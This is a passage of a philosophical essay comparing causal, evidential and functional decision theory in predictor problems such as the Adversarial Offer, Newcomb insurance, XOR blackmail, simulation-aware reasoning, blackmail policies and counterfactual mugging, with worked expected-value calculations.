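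Schwarz accepts this result. He compares the case with Newcomb's problem, where the predictor arranges better options for people who follow EDT. A CDT agent who holds Box A finds a debt in it because the seller expected him to swap, and by then keeping the box would only leave him worse off. His position is consistent, but it means that ratifiability is not a general protection against predictors.

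### Newcomb insurance and whether such a seller could exist

Instability might also help CDT by making its followers too hard to predict. Neal argues for this in his discussion of Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem.

The participant takes one box or two, as in Newcomb's problem, but the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast "one box" and nothing otherwise. Before he opens it, he must bet on whether the forecast was correct. A bet that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These bets are fair if the predictor is right 75% of the time, and we can suppose that she is right 80% of the time. The total payoffs are:

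| | She forecast "one box" | She forecast "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once the participant has chosen his boxes, both theories tell him to bet that she was right, which is worth 0.8 × $25 − 0.2 × $75 = $5. So he ends up with the payoffs in the first or third row. But whatever she forecast, the fourth row is $50 better than the first, and the second row is $50 better than the third. Two-boxers often tell one-boxers that they could have done better whatever the predictor did. Ahmed argues that one can say the same to a CDT agent in this problem, so the complaint doesn't favour CDT over EDT.

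Neal answers that nobody could set up Newcomb insurance by realistic means. He considers a participant who uses CDT to choose a complete plan. Only the two plans that bet on an error are undominated, and each looks better the more firmly the participant settles on the other. Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that changes the number, and a timer that will make the choice final at a moment the participant can't foresee. The participant keeps pressing the button as his beliefs change. Passing thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair affect the exact timing of the presses, which determines the final number, so the participant is in effect choosing at random without having decided to.

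Neal concludes that forbidding randomising in this problem means forbidding the use of CDT. A predictor could be right 80% of the time about such a person only by simulating his thoughts in detail. The participant would then have to accept that he might be the simulation, whose choice determines what goes into the box. Neal calculates that CDT and EDT then both recommend taking one box and betting that the predictor was right, for a payoff of nearly $125.

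Neal asks whether the same argument shows that the Adversarial Offer is impossible, but leaves the question open. I doubt that it does. A seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance, and people who waver between two boxes may still have habits, such as starting with the one on the left. Neal is also discussing human beings. A seller could predict a deterministic program's choice by running a copy, which would choose the same box however many times the program changed its mind first.

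Running the copy is a kind of simulation, so Neal could reply that the buyer should allow for the possibility that he is the copy. That reply resolves Newcomb insurance but not this case. Suppose the buyer is sure that his counterpart will buy nothing. If he is the real buyer, both boxes are full and he gains $2 by buying one. If he is the simulation, buying Box 1 leaves that box empty, but the real buyer loses nothing because he doesn't buy a box. Buying is therefore worth $1 on average and declining is worth nothing, so declining is still unstable.

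### Dismissing the case or accepting the loss

A defender of CDT might grant that the seller could exist but say that the theory isn't meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this to the complaint that it is unfair to judge a car by how it performs underwater. The reply is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for CDT, which relies on Newcomb's problem, another case involving a predictor. Someone can consistently set both problems aside, but they still need another theory for agents whom others can predict, including computer programs.

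A bolder defender accepts the loss. She can point out that sensible agents often change their minds about what to do as their situation changes. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem has examined him, a CDT agent would pay to bind himself to taking one box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it. Afterwards, he takes both. When both boxes are transparent, EDT agents would also pay to bind themselves to taking one box before they see the contents, but they take both once they have seen the money.

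In each of these examples, something happens between the two decisions that justifies the change. The CDT agent loses his influence over the contents, and the EDT agent learns what they are. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday in the seller's scheme. She has already made her prediction, and the buyer learns nothing new about the boxes. He values Tuesday's purchase differently only because it is a future act on Monday and a present one on Tuesday. Whether any Dutch book refutes a theory is a separate question, but a defender of CDT who rejects all arguments from sequences of choices still has to explain the average loss of 25 cents in the basic offer, which involves a single choice.

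### Valuing whole plans

The sure loss arises because the buyer's preferences on Monday and Tuesday conflict, so he could avoid it by choosing one policy for both days and following it. He has four policies: pay the fee, buy Box 1, buy Box 2, or refuse everything. He will never choose to pay the 20-cent fee, because refusing everything costs nothing. But this doesn't help him with the basic offer, where he makes only one decision. Choosing a policy there is the same as choosing an act, so he still buys a box.

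Oesterheld and Conitzer also find it hard to say when the policy should start. Suppose the buyer decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If he follows the policy he would have wanted to commit to before his first decision, he takes one box, because on Thursday that policy could still influence Friday's examination. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision comes on Saturday, after the examination, and he takes both boxes. It is strange that his choice of boxes should depend on whether he had an unrelated decision to make on Thursday.

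The method also has trouble with couples. Suppose the seller makes the Monday offer to the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory. If the couple follow standard CDT, the wife pays $0.20 to keep her husband away from the boxes. It isn't clear whether a policy for one person should cover what the other does.

*A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) develops a version of CDT that removes the awkward difference between the values of present and future acts. Rothfus designed it for a related sequential problem by Jack Spencer, where it avoids the violation that Spencer found. Schwarz, however, doubts that a causal decision theorist should expect individual acts to match the best plan. He observes that in a version of Newcomb insurance with a coin, a plan can have the highest causal expected value only if the agent believes he won't choose it. An agent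 can hardly be blamed for not carrying out a plan that stops looking best once he adopts it.

### Using several probabilities, or avoiding risk

The argument that a CDT buyer always expects to gain at least 50 cents from buying one of the boxes assumes that he has a single credence for each possible prediction. He might instead use a set of probability distributions and judge each option by its lowest expected value across the set. If one distribution gives Box 1 only a 25% chance of containing money and another gives Box 2 the same chance, he values each purchase at −$0.25 and buys neither box. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, since that is $1,000 better under every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this as one of the more serious ways to repair CDT.

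Aversion to risk has a similar effect. Solomon applies it to Spencer and Wells's Frustrater, a close relative of the Adversarial Offer. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that share $100. If the Frustrater predicted that he would take a particular box, the $100 is in the other. If she predicted the envelope, each box contains $50. Under standard CDT, an agent always prefers one of the boxes to the envelope. Solomon uses a rule devised by Lara Buchak, under which an agent starts from an option's worst outcome and gives less weight to the chance of anything better. If the agent squares those chances, and thinks that the Frustrater is 50% likely to have predicted the envelope and 25% likely to have predicted each box, he values each box at $31.25 and takes the $40.

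We can apply the same rule to the seller's boxes. The worst outcome of a purchase is −$1, and the best is $3 higher. If P is the probability that the box contains money, a buyer who squares his chances values the purchase at

−1 + 3 × P²

At P = 0.5 this is −$0.25, so he declines. But once he knows he will decline, he should think it at least 75% likely that each box is full, because the seller is usually right. The purchase is then worth at least −1 + 3 × 0.75², or about 69 cents, so he wants to buy. The buyer with several distributions has the same problem if all of them reflect the seller's accuracy. Both methods stop him from buying only as long as he judges the boxes by the beliefs he held before he considered his own decision.

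### Theories that walk away

EDT doesn't need any of these repairs. An EDT agent values a purchase at −$0.25 and declining at nothing, so he declines. Noticing that both boxes are probably full doesn't change his mind, because buying one would be evidence that it was empty. Schwarz's undecided buyer can do better than this against a seller who can't foresee his choice, but the EDT agent loses nothing to either kind of seller.

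An FDT agent also declines when the seller predicts by modelling his reasoning. If his procedure yields "Box 1", the model probably yielded it too, so Box 1 is probably empty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) argue from Ahmed's coin case that the possible states of the world CDT considers leave something out, and they offer FDT as the remedy. They admit that a full statement of FDT needs an account of what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave a different output, even though that is logically impossible. They also admit that it needs a way to tell when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same procedure. Similarity is a problem if the seller has merely noticed that the buyer tends to pick the box on the left, but not if the seller runs an exact copy of the buyer's program.

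## Handling a truthful predictor who chooses what to tell you

An EDT agent declines to buy the seller's boxes because she treats her choice as evidence about what is in them. The same reasoning can lose her money when a predictor sells nothing and never lies, but chooses what to tell her.

### Being told what you will do

The smallest case is the one in which a perfect, honest predictor announces that you will give it $5 for nothing. A literal-minded agent reasons that the predictor is never wrong, so she is certain to pay, so the probability that she refuses is zero. EDT values refusing by what she can expect given that she refuses, and the formula for this divides by the probability of refusing:

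Pr(keeps the $5 | refuses) = Pr(keeps the $5 and refuses) / Pr(refuses) = 0/0

This fraction is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT skips any act with probability zero, so paying is the only act left to consider. She pays, and the prediction comes true.

She overlooks why she heard the announcement at all. An honest predictor can say "you will give me $5" only to someone who will pay after hearing it. Someone disposed to refuse would make the sentence false, so the predictor never says it to them.

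Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, warn that predictors can manipulate an agent by choosing what information to share. If there is a situation in which you do as predicted, the predictor can control you by choosing which prediction to announce. But they add that you choose your pattern of responses in the first place, and can choose it to your own advantage. Suppose the predictor may announce either that you will pay or that you won't. You then have four possible patterns:

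| Your pattern | After "you will pay" | After "you will not pay" | What an honest predictor can announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | pay | pay | "you will pay" |
| Never pay | refuse | refuse | "you will not pay" |
| Do as predicted | pay | refuse | either |
| Do the opposite | refuse | pay | neither |

A greedy predictor collects from people who always pay and from people who do as predicted, because it can choose which prediction to announce. It can't truthfully announce any prediction to someone who always does the opposite, but a liar who knows her habit can tell her that she will keep her money, and she will hand it over. Never paying is safe against both the truthful predictor and the liar. If the predictor gives $10 to everyone who hands over $5, you should pay to get the $10, whether or not it announced a prediction.

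Suppose you have decided never to pay, and a stranger says the words to you anyway. Either he is fallible or lying, or you are about to change your mind. If he is merely fallible, even an EDT agent has no difficulty. In that case her refusing has a probability above zero, and if she refuses, she keeps her $5 and his prediction is wrong, which does her no harm.

An agent can also become too certain of her own behaviour without any predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that chooses between $5 and $10 by searching for proofs about what it would get in each case. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it proves the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it takes the $5. The second half of the sentence is then true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true. So a proof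 of the sentence would make it true. By Löb's theorem, any sentence for which this can be proved is itself provable. Given enough time, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Adding a little doubt doesn't always help. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1. She infers that if she takes the $100, a ray has probably hit her and she will lose $900 overall. She therefore takes the $1, which keeps her belief about herself accurate. CDT and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100.

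Demski and Garrabrant consider a remedy in which the agent occasionally tries each act, for instance by doing something different whenever it is too sure what it will do. As with the person who does the opposite, nobody can truthfully tell such an agent for certain what it is about to do. They point out that the remedy can still mislead the agent. A security guard who steals once at random may learn that stealing pays, although an employer who could read his character would never have hired a habitual thief.

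### The letter about termites

The termite letter from the first section, known as XOR Blackmail, can extract money from an agent who is quite unsure what she will do. The writer finds out whether the house has termites, works out whether the owner would pay the $1,000, and sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true.

Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor never errs. Compare 10,000 owners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse:

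| | 9,900 houses without termites | 100 houses with termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | The letter arrives and each owner loses $1,000 | No letter arrives and each owner loses $1,000,000 |
| Owners who would refuse | No letter arrives and nobody loses anything | The letter arrives and each owner loses $1,000,000 |

An EDT owner who is holding the letter pays, because only two outcomes remain. Either she pays, her house has no termites, and she loses $1,000, or she refuses, it has termites, and she loses $1,000,000.

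But both groups have 100 infested houses. Being willing to pay changes when the letter arrives but has no effect on the termites. Payers lose $10,990 on average ($10,000 in termite damage and $990 in payments), while refusers lose only the $10,000.

The writer can make the EDT owner lose far more than the extra $990 by raising the demand. Once the letter has arrived, she no longer uses the original 1% in her calculation. She compares the demand with the full $1,000,000, so she would pay even $999,000. At that demand, owners like her would lose $999,010 on average, compared with $10,000 for refusers facing the same danger.

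*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) gives an earlier version with similar proportions. An artificial agent that trades on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has read its source code sends it a letter of the same kind and asks for $100 million. An agent that follows EDT pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. On average, the scandal alone would cost the agent $600,000, but an agent that pays loses about $100.2 million.

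The writer doesn't need to be infallible either. Suppose her letter says that she relied on a prediction of the owner's response, and that her predictions are right 52% of the time. An EDT owner then puts the chance of termites at about 0.92% if the owner pays and 1.08% if the owner refuses. That difference is worth nearly $1,600 to the owner, who therefore still pays the $1,000. The writer can also send another letter next month about dry rot or a gas leak, since any unlikely disaster would work.

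Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the usual defences of EDT fail here. The tickle defence depends on a feeling like Susan's craving for a cigarette, and the termite letter case has no equivalent. Even an owner with perfect knowledge of her own beliefs and desires would find that, given the letter, paying is correlated with a sound house. Requiring her choice to be ratifiable doesn't help either, because she still wants to pay when she knows she will.

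An EDT owner avoids paying only if she is completely certain that she will refuse, because paying then has probability zero and is left out of the comparison. The certainty that would save her $1,000 here is the same kind that made the literal-minded agent hand over $5. Yudkowsky and Soares take up an objection by the philosopher James Joyce, that a theory can hardly be called the correct account of rational choice if someone else has to work out the best act and convince the agent that she will do it.

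### The evidentialist's defence, and two reasons to refuse

A defender of EDT can answer that the owner has already received the letter and must decide what to do now. Every recipient who pays turns out to have a sound house, and every recipient who refuses turns out to have termites, so those who pay are $999,000 better off. The calculation that favours refusing includes owners who never received a letter, and she is not in their situation.

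Those figures are correct. They result from how the writer chooses her recipients, since she writes to payers only when their houses are sound and to refusers only when their houses are infested. Suppose a magazine mails a subscription offer only to healthy people who will accept it and sick people who will decline. Every recipient who subscribes is healthy, but nobody would subscribe to improve their health.

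The evidentialist can reply that this comparison assumes what it should prove, since she holds that an act's value as evidence is a reason to perform it, but she can't so easily dismiss her own earlier preferences. Before any letter arrives, her willingness to pay is no evidence about termites, and she knows that being a payer would cost her $990 on average. She would therefore spend up to that amount on a contract that stopped her from paying. Once the letter comes, she would spend up to $999,000 to get out of the same contract, even though she has gained no power over the termites.

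Another defence is that extortion is a form of attack, and that someone who hates a particular decision theory can always make its followers suffer. But the letter-writer isn't this kind of attacker, because she does no damage, threatens none, and takes nothing from owners who would refuse. She gains only from people who were free to keep their money, so she is exploiting them in the sense defined at the start.

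CDT and FDT owners both refuse, but Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they have different reasons. The CDT owner takes the chance of termites as given. Let p be that chance once the letter has arrived. Then:

- paying loses $1,000 + p × $1,000,000
- refusing loses p × $1,000,000

Refusing is $1,000 better whatever p is. If he trusts the writer and knows that he himself refuses such demands, he is certain that he has termites, but paying would not remove them.

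The FDT owner asks what would happen if her decision procedure gave a different answer to the letter. The writer has modelled that procedure, so its answer affects both when the writer sends the letter and how she responds. She loses $10,990 on average if the answer is "pay" and $10,000 if it is "refuse". She therefore calculates that refusing saves her $990 on average, which is the difference in average loss between the two groups of owners.

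CDT protects the owner because paying can't change whether the house has termites. It doesn't protect against an ordinary blackmailer who will do damage unless paid.

### Impostors who copy the letter

An impostor can send the same letter without inspecting the house or predicting anybody. Suppose that each owner has come to the notice of one letter-writer, who is either genuine and infallible or an impostor who writes to everyone. An EDT owner then allows for both possibilities, using the same 1% chance of termites:

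| Share of writers who are genuine | Expected loss if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | pays |
| 50% | $6,025 | $19,802 | pays |
| 5% | $10,505 | $10,521 | just pays |
| 1% | $10,901 | $10,100 | refuses |

To see where the second row comes from, take an owner who would pay. A letter reaches her whenever her house is sound, because both types of writer then send one. If her house has termites, only an impostor writes. The chance of termites, given a letter and payment, is therefore

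(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.50%

If she would refuse, both types write when the house is infested and only impostors write when it is sound, so the chance is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1.98%

The difference of about 1.5 percentage points is worth nearly $14,800 to her, far more than the $1,000 demand.

When half the writers are genuine, a payer hands over an average of $995 per letter, $500 of which goes to impostors. Honest letter-writers therefore make it profitable to send dishonest letters. As with the woman who left $1,000 for anyone who claimed to predict her, more impostors will arrive as long as there is money to be made. Suspicion protects EDT owners only once impostors have made honest letters so rare that fewer than about 4.9% of writers are genuine, at which point the owners stop paying.

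### Paying not to know

An EDT owner who foresees all this could protect herself by never reading such letters. A predictor who knows that she will throw the letter away unread also knows that she won't pay. She therefore loses $10,000 on average, the same as someone who refuses to pay, and having the letters thrown away unread is worth up to $990 to her.

An EDT agent can end up paying to avoid true information. Economists usually hold that free information cannot make a rational agent expect to do worse, since she can always ignore it. An EDT agent can't rely on this, because learning a fact changes what her later choices are evidence for, and so changes what she will do.

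Isaacs and Levinstein illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box before she chooses, unless she pays them $1. An EDT agent knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are, because her choice will no longer be evidence about them. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this and probably left the opaque box empty. If she doesn't see the contents, she will take only the opaque box and probably find a million dollars in it, so she pays the $1.

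An EDT agent would pay far more than $1 to keep the curtain closed. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she expects to get $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she doesn't, so whoever controls the curtain could charge her up to $979,000 to keep it closed. A CDT agent pays nothing, because he takes both boxes in either case and thinks the contents are already fixed. An FDT agent also pays nothing, because she would take only the one box even if she could see that it was full.

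Isaacs and Levinstein don't consider this case decisive. The fee stops the agent from later making a choice she already regards as a mistake, and people often pay to prevent such choices. They present another case, Torture, in which no later decision is at stake.

Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. If it lands tails, they will torture their prisoner, John. If it lands heads, they will release him unharmed. First they put him through two rounds in which a light flashes red or green. In each round, the light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash will also be red. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

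John now sees a red light. If he isn't someone who pays, the light is straightforward evidence, and he is 90% confident that he faces torture. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round, and the light might be red only because he rigged it in the first. The light is then weaker evidence, and in a version that Isaacs and Levinstein calculate in detail, his confidence falls to 86.7%. An EDT agent prefers the lower probability of torture, so he pays.

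Paying doesn't affect the coin. People who pay face torture as often as people who don't, but they see more red lights, so each red light is weaker evidence that they will be tortured. If escaping torture is worth $1,000,000 to John, a drop of 3.3 percentage points in his chance of torture would justify paying over $16,000 for each red light, even if he has to pay twice.

Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people the day before a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends random false alarms. The false alarms make each warning less worrying without preventing any migraines. An EDT agent wouldn't buy the false alarms for the future, because they wouldn't change her risk of a migraine. But if she has just received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she bought them long ago. In Torture, John's payment now is evidence that he also paid in the earlier round, if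 there was one.

Isaacs and Levinstein think XOR Blackmail also supports the charge that EDT manages the news instead of the world, but that Torture supports it more strongly, because it requires no exotic predictor, only that John predict himself. Some philosophers regard memory loss as a failure of rationality, so they mention a variant in which John has a twin who is sure to decide as he does. They also accept that EDT would plausibly give a different verdict if it approved only ratifiable choices, but they are sceptical of that requirement because it sometimes forbids every option, as it did in the basic Adversarial Offer.

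Avoiding evidence can cost more than the fee. If an owner refuses to pay, the termite letter arrives only when her house is infested, so it gives her a free and reliable warning. If early treatment would cut the damage from $1,000,000 to $800,000, an owner who reads the letter and refuses to pay saves $2,000 more on average than one who throws it away unread. To protect herself without losing such warnings, an EDT agent would need to know in advance which messages are safe to read, and a predictor can make that hard to tell by wording messages carefully.

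### When the predictor simulates you

To predict how you will respond to an announcement, a predictor has to model you hearing it. The most direct way is to simulate your thoughts in detail, tell the simulated person that the prediction is already made, and see what she does. The LessWrong post *Omega lies* points out that this statement is false when the simulated person hears it, because the prediction depends on what she does next. Even a predictor that is honest with every real participant may therefore have deceived a simulated one.

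If we stipulate that the predictor never lies to anyone, simulated or real, then hearing that it has already predicted you proves that you are real. A CDT agent who heard this would conclude that nothing she does can affect the opaque box, and would take both boxes. But a simulated CDT agent who heard the same words and trusted them equally would also take both, and the predictor would leave the real opaque box empty.

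A commenter suggested that the predictor could avoid lying by saying that either it is simulating you to learn your response, or this is reality and it has already predicted what you will do. The predictor could also avoid the problem by predicting without simulating, as a programmer can sometimes tell what a program will print without running it. Others replied that a perfect forecast of a decision this complicated would have to reproduce every part of your thinking that affects it, which amounts to simulating you. Neal's statistical predictor avoids this problem because she doesn't claim to be perfect.

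The termite letter raises the same issue. A simulated owner reads it whether or not the writer sends it, so she is in the same position as someone who hears from an impostor. If an EDT owner treats every reading of the letter as equally likely to be hers, her probabilities of termites are the same as they would be if half the writers were genuine, and she still pays.

### Why a CDT agent might take one box

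Neal argues that once you allow for being the simulation, CDT recommends taking one box. Your choice has a different effect depending on which of the two you are. If you are the real participant, taking one box means leaving $1,000 behind. If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real participant's box. Suppose you think the two equally likely and want the real participant to do well. The causal benefit of taking one box is then:

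0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Under CDT, taking one box is better whenever the chance that you are the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the result doesn't require a 50% credence. It also doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy or on what the other version of you does.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post, reaches the same conclusion with a 50% credence and the further assumption that the other version of you is equally likely to take one box or both. Taking one box is then worth $750,250 to the real participant, and taking both is worth $250,750. The post also extends the argument to counterfactual mugging, where a CDT agent again pays.

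A commenter objected that a theory that lets a decision affect an earlier prediction is no longer CDT. Neal replied that nothing runs backwards in time, since the simulated person chooses first, then the predictor fills the box, and then the real person chooses. The only odd feature is that you don't know whether you are the simulated person or the real one. He compares this to knowing that you are descended from someone famous but not whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, which doesn't stop you from reasoning about causes.

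The argument depends on what a simulated person would care about. If she cared only about her own fate, neither choice would benefit her, because the predictor will presumably switch her off once she has answered. She should then choose as if she were real, and CDT tells her to take both boxes. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her to be indifferent to someone with almost exactly her thoughts, especially when she may be that person. The LessWrong post concedes that assuming she would care about her real counterpart may be a weak point, but suggests that anyone designing an agent would want to build in this concern.

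The predictor could also let the simulated participant enjoy simulated money. A commenter on *Omega lies* argued that a CDT agent who valued this money as highly as real money should take both boxes, because she would probably be in a simulation, where the predictor has not yet predicted her choice. But the simulated box must have contents too, and the argument fails if the predictor chooses them based on an earlier simulation.

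Another commenter raised the more general problem that this kind of CDT agent needs a way to recognise copies of itself. It isn't clear whether a rough or encrypted simulation counts, or why a simulation should count when a forecast made by other means does not. Neal accepts a sharp distinction between the two, since he takes one box only if the predictor simulates him.

### People who merely claim to run simulations

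The simulation argument weakens a CDT agent's protection against claimed predictors, because she can no longer be certain that her choice has no effect on the box. Suppose a stranger says that he simulates everyone he approaches and has filled the box accordingly. Let q be her credence that he is telling the truth, and suppose that if he is, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. The chance that she is the simulation is then q/2, and she leaves her $1,000 with him if

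q/2 > 1/1,001

This requires a credence of about 0.2%. An EDT agent facing a claimed predictor with 99% accuracy needed about 0.1%, so the two agents are now almost equally resistant. For the man who asks for $100 against a prize of $10,000, the CDT agent's threshold rises to about 2%.

The argument therefore does open CDT to impostors in principle, but they would find it hard to use against a human being. Neal says that such simulations are far beyond present technology and that quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, although a copy good enough to think similar thoughts might be possible. The stranger would also need to have scanned her without her noticing. She should give much less than 0.2% credence to all of this being true.

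A claimant could try to improve his chances by saying that he runs many simulations. That makes it more likely that the participant is one of them, but gives each simulation less influence on the prediction. In Neal's example, the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, so a simulated participant's choice matters only if the other two disagree. Her best policy is then to use a random device and take one box with a probability of about 0.9998. This earns eight cents more on average than the million dollars from always taking one box. With a million simulations, one simulated choice would almost never change the prediction.

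The claimant also weakens his own case if he convinces her that he can simulate people in detail, because she then has to consider that he may be simulating her for some other purpose, with no real participant and no real money. Her choice would make no difference in a simulation like that, so the more likely she thinks it is, the less she has to gain by taking one box. Neal sets the possibility of such a simulation aside in his analysis but says it would be a serious concern in reality.

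A computer program has much weaker grounds for doubt, since anyone who has its code, such as the seller of the two boxes, can run a copy. Neal leaves open whether the correct decision is the same for such a program as for a human, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs are two conscious beings or one. But if the program follows CDT and accepts that it might be the copy, it can't dismiss a claimant who has its code as easily as a person can dismiss a stranger who says he has scanned her brain. The claimant would still have to show that he had put money in the box.

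## Choosing a policy for threats and for requests from predictors

A blackmailer only needs to be able to do damage and to find people who will pay him not to. He doesn't have to put money in a box or show that he has predicted anyone. Once his threat has arrived, paying usually leaves the victim better off than refusing, so CDT and EDT agents pay. Defenders of FDT reply that blackmailers choose whom to threaten, so an agent should choose a policy, a rule fixed in advance for every situation she might meet, and consider how it affects what others do to her.

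### A known refuser is not worth threatening

In a case devised by Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts her victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects him to pay.

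An FDT agent who imagines receiving the blackmailer's letter notes that she has already predicted how his decision procedure responds to it. She starts the program only if the procedure's output is "pay", so a policy of paying loses him $1,000 and a policy of refusing loses him nothing. He therefore refuses, and because her predictions are never wrong, he never receives the letter.

Whether a blackmailer exploits people who pay, in the sense defined at the start, depends on what counts as an option. After the threat arrives, the victim, like someone facing a robber, loses something whichever choice he makes. But if he also had the option of being a person who refuses, he could have lost nothing, and the blackmailer has exploited him.

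Real blackmailers make mistakes, and some don't try to predict anyone. Suppose each person meets one blackmailer, who can demand $1,000 and threaten $10,000 of harm. Most blackmailers predict how people will respond, are right 95% of the time, and threaten only those they expect to pay. The remaining share, s, threaten everyone. Both kinds carry out the threat if the victim refuses to pay.

| | Average loss to a selective blackmailer | Loss to one who threatens everyone | Average loss overall |
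|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always pays | 0.95 × $1,000 = $950 | $1,000 | $950 + $50s |
| Someone who always refuses | 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 | $10,000 | $500 + $9,500s |

Refusing is the better policy when

500 + 9,500s < 950 + 50s

which simplifies to s < 450/9,450, or about 4.8%. If 2% of blackmailers threaten everyone, refusers lose $690 on average and payers lose $951. If 10% do, refusers lose $1,450 and payers $955.

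The policy also depends on how well other people can predict what the agent will do. If blackmailers can't distinguish a refuser from other people, they will threaten the refuser just as often. Even if every blackmailer is selective, refusing is better only if their accuracy R satisfies (1 − R) × 10,000 < R × 1,000, so R must be above about 91%. FDT therefore doesn't recommend refusing all blackmail, and it may well recommend paying a criminal who is a poor judge of character.

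If blackmailers bluff often enough, refusing becomes the better policy. Once a victim has refused, carrying out the threat gains the blackmailer nothing, except perhaps a reputation, and may expose him to the police. Suppose blackmailers who threaten everyone carry out only one threat in ten. Refusing them then costs $1,000 on average, the same as paying, so refusing is better overall as long as there are any selective blackmailers.

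### Paying after a coin toss you have lost

Choosing by policy can also lead an agent to hand over money when nobody has threatened her. In counterfactual mugging, which Nesov (2009) introduced, Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it had predicted that you would pay $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for the $100. Omega is completely honest, and you will never meet it again.

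Paying now brings you nothing and is no evidence of any gain, so standard versions of CDT and EDT both refuse. Before the toss, however, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If you had known about the game in advance, you would gladly have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused to pay. But Omega tells you about it only after the coin has landed. Nesov also stipulates that the coin would land tails in nearly every branch of a quantum universe, so you can't justify paying on the grounds that it benefits other versions of yourself.

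*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes FDT as a generalisation of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent follows the plan she would have chosen before learning which situation she is in. She pays, because the plan that includes paying was worth $4,950. FDT's authors usually write it as selecting an act, but *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) points to a footnote in which they say they prefer a version that selects a whole policy.

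The same post gives an example without a predictor or a coin. A thousand identical agents each receive a different serial number and can't communicate. Each can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. CDT and EDT agents never volunteer, so they all get nothing. Agents who choose a policy before looking at their numbers could adopt "number 1 volunteers and the rest don't", which has an expected value of about $999,000 for each of them. Number 1 then pays $1 and gets nothing in return. But a policy that names number 2 is equally good, and FDT doesn't specify how to choose between tied policies.

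A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* compared the problem to an everyday case. A company is selling its last two $100 lottery tickets, one of which wins $10,000. You are out when its van comes by, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100. Many people would feel they owed it to him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But others in the thread pointed out that you will go on living near Bob and want favours from him in future. Bob also didn't make your winnings depend on whether you would have repaid a loss, as Omega does. Omega offers no future favours, so the intuition that you should repay Bob only weakly supports paying Omega.

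### Impostors whose coin always lands tails

Counterfactual mugging is easy to imitate. In the same thread, someone introduced himself as Omega, said his coin had come up tails and asked every reader for $100, and another reader replied that they didn't believe him.

Suppose that impostors always announce tails, and let h be the probability that the person asking you is genuine. A genuine predictor's coin lands heads as often as tails, so for every genuine request there is on average one occasion on which you would receive $10,000. Agreeing to requests therefore costs $100 each time and brings in h × $10,000 on average, so the policy pays only if

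h × 10,000 > 100

and h must be above 1%.

This is the probability that someone who asks for money is genuine. The corresponding figure for everyone who approaches you is higher. If a share g of them are genuine, the policy gains $4,950g from them and loses $100 × (1 − g) to impostors, so it pays when g is above 100/5,050, or 1.98%. The figures differ because a genuine predictor asks for money only half the time and an impostor always asks, so when 1.98% of the people you meet are genuine, only 1% of requests come from genuine predictors.

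The required probability is 1%, the same as for the man who says he paid $10,000 into your account yesterday. You can check that man's claim against your bank statement, but the counterfactual mugger only claims that he would have paid you. You can still check whether he has paid other people. If he is a genuine predictor with a fair coin, about as many people will have received $10,000 from him as were asked for $100. If you pick ten of his previous encounters yourself, the probability that a fair coin landed tails in all of them is 1 in 1,024.

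One reply in the thread stressed that a policy of paying a real Omega doesn't require paying anyone who repeats Omega's words. Another objection, which came up in connection with claims of enormous stakes, is that a rival might reward people who refuse to pay. This matters only if you have some reason to expect such a rival.

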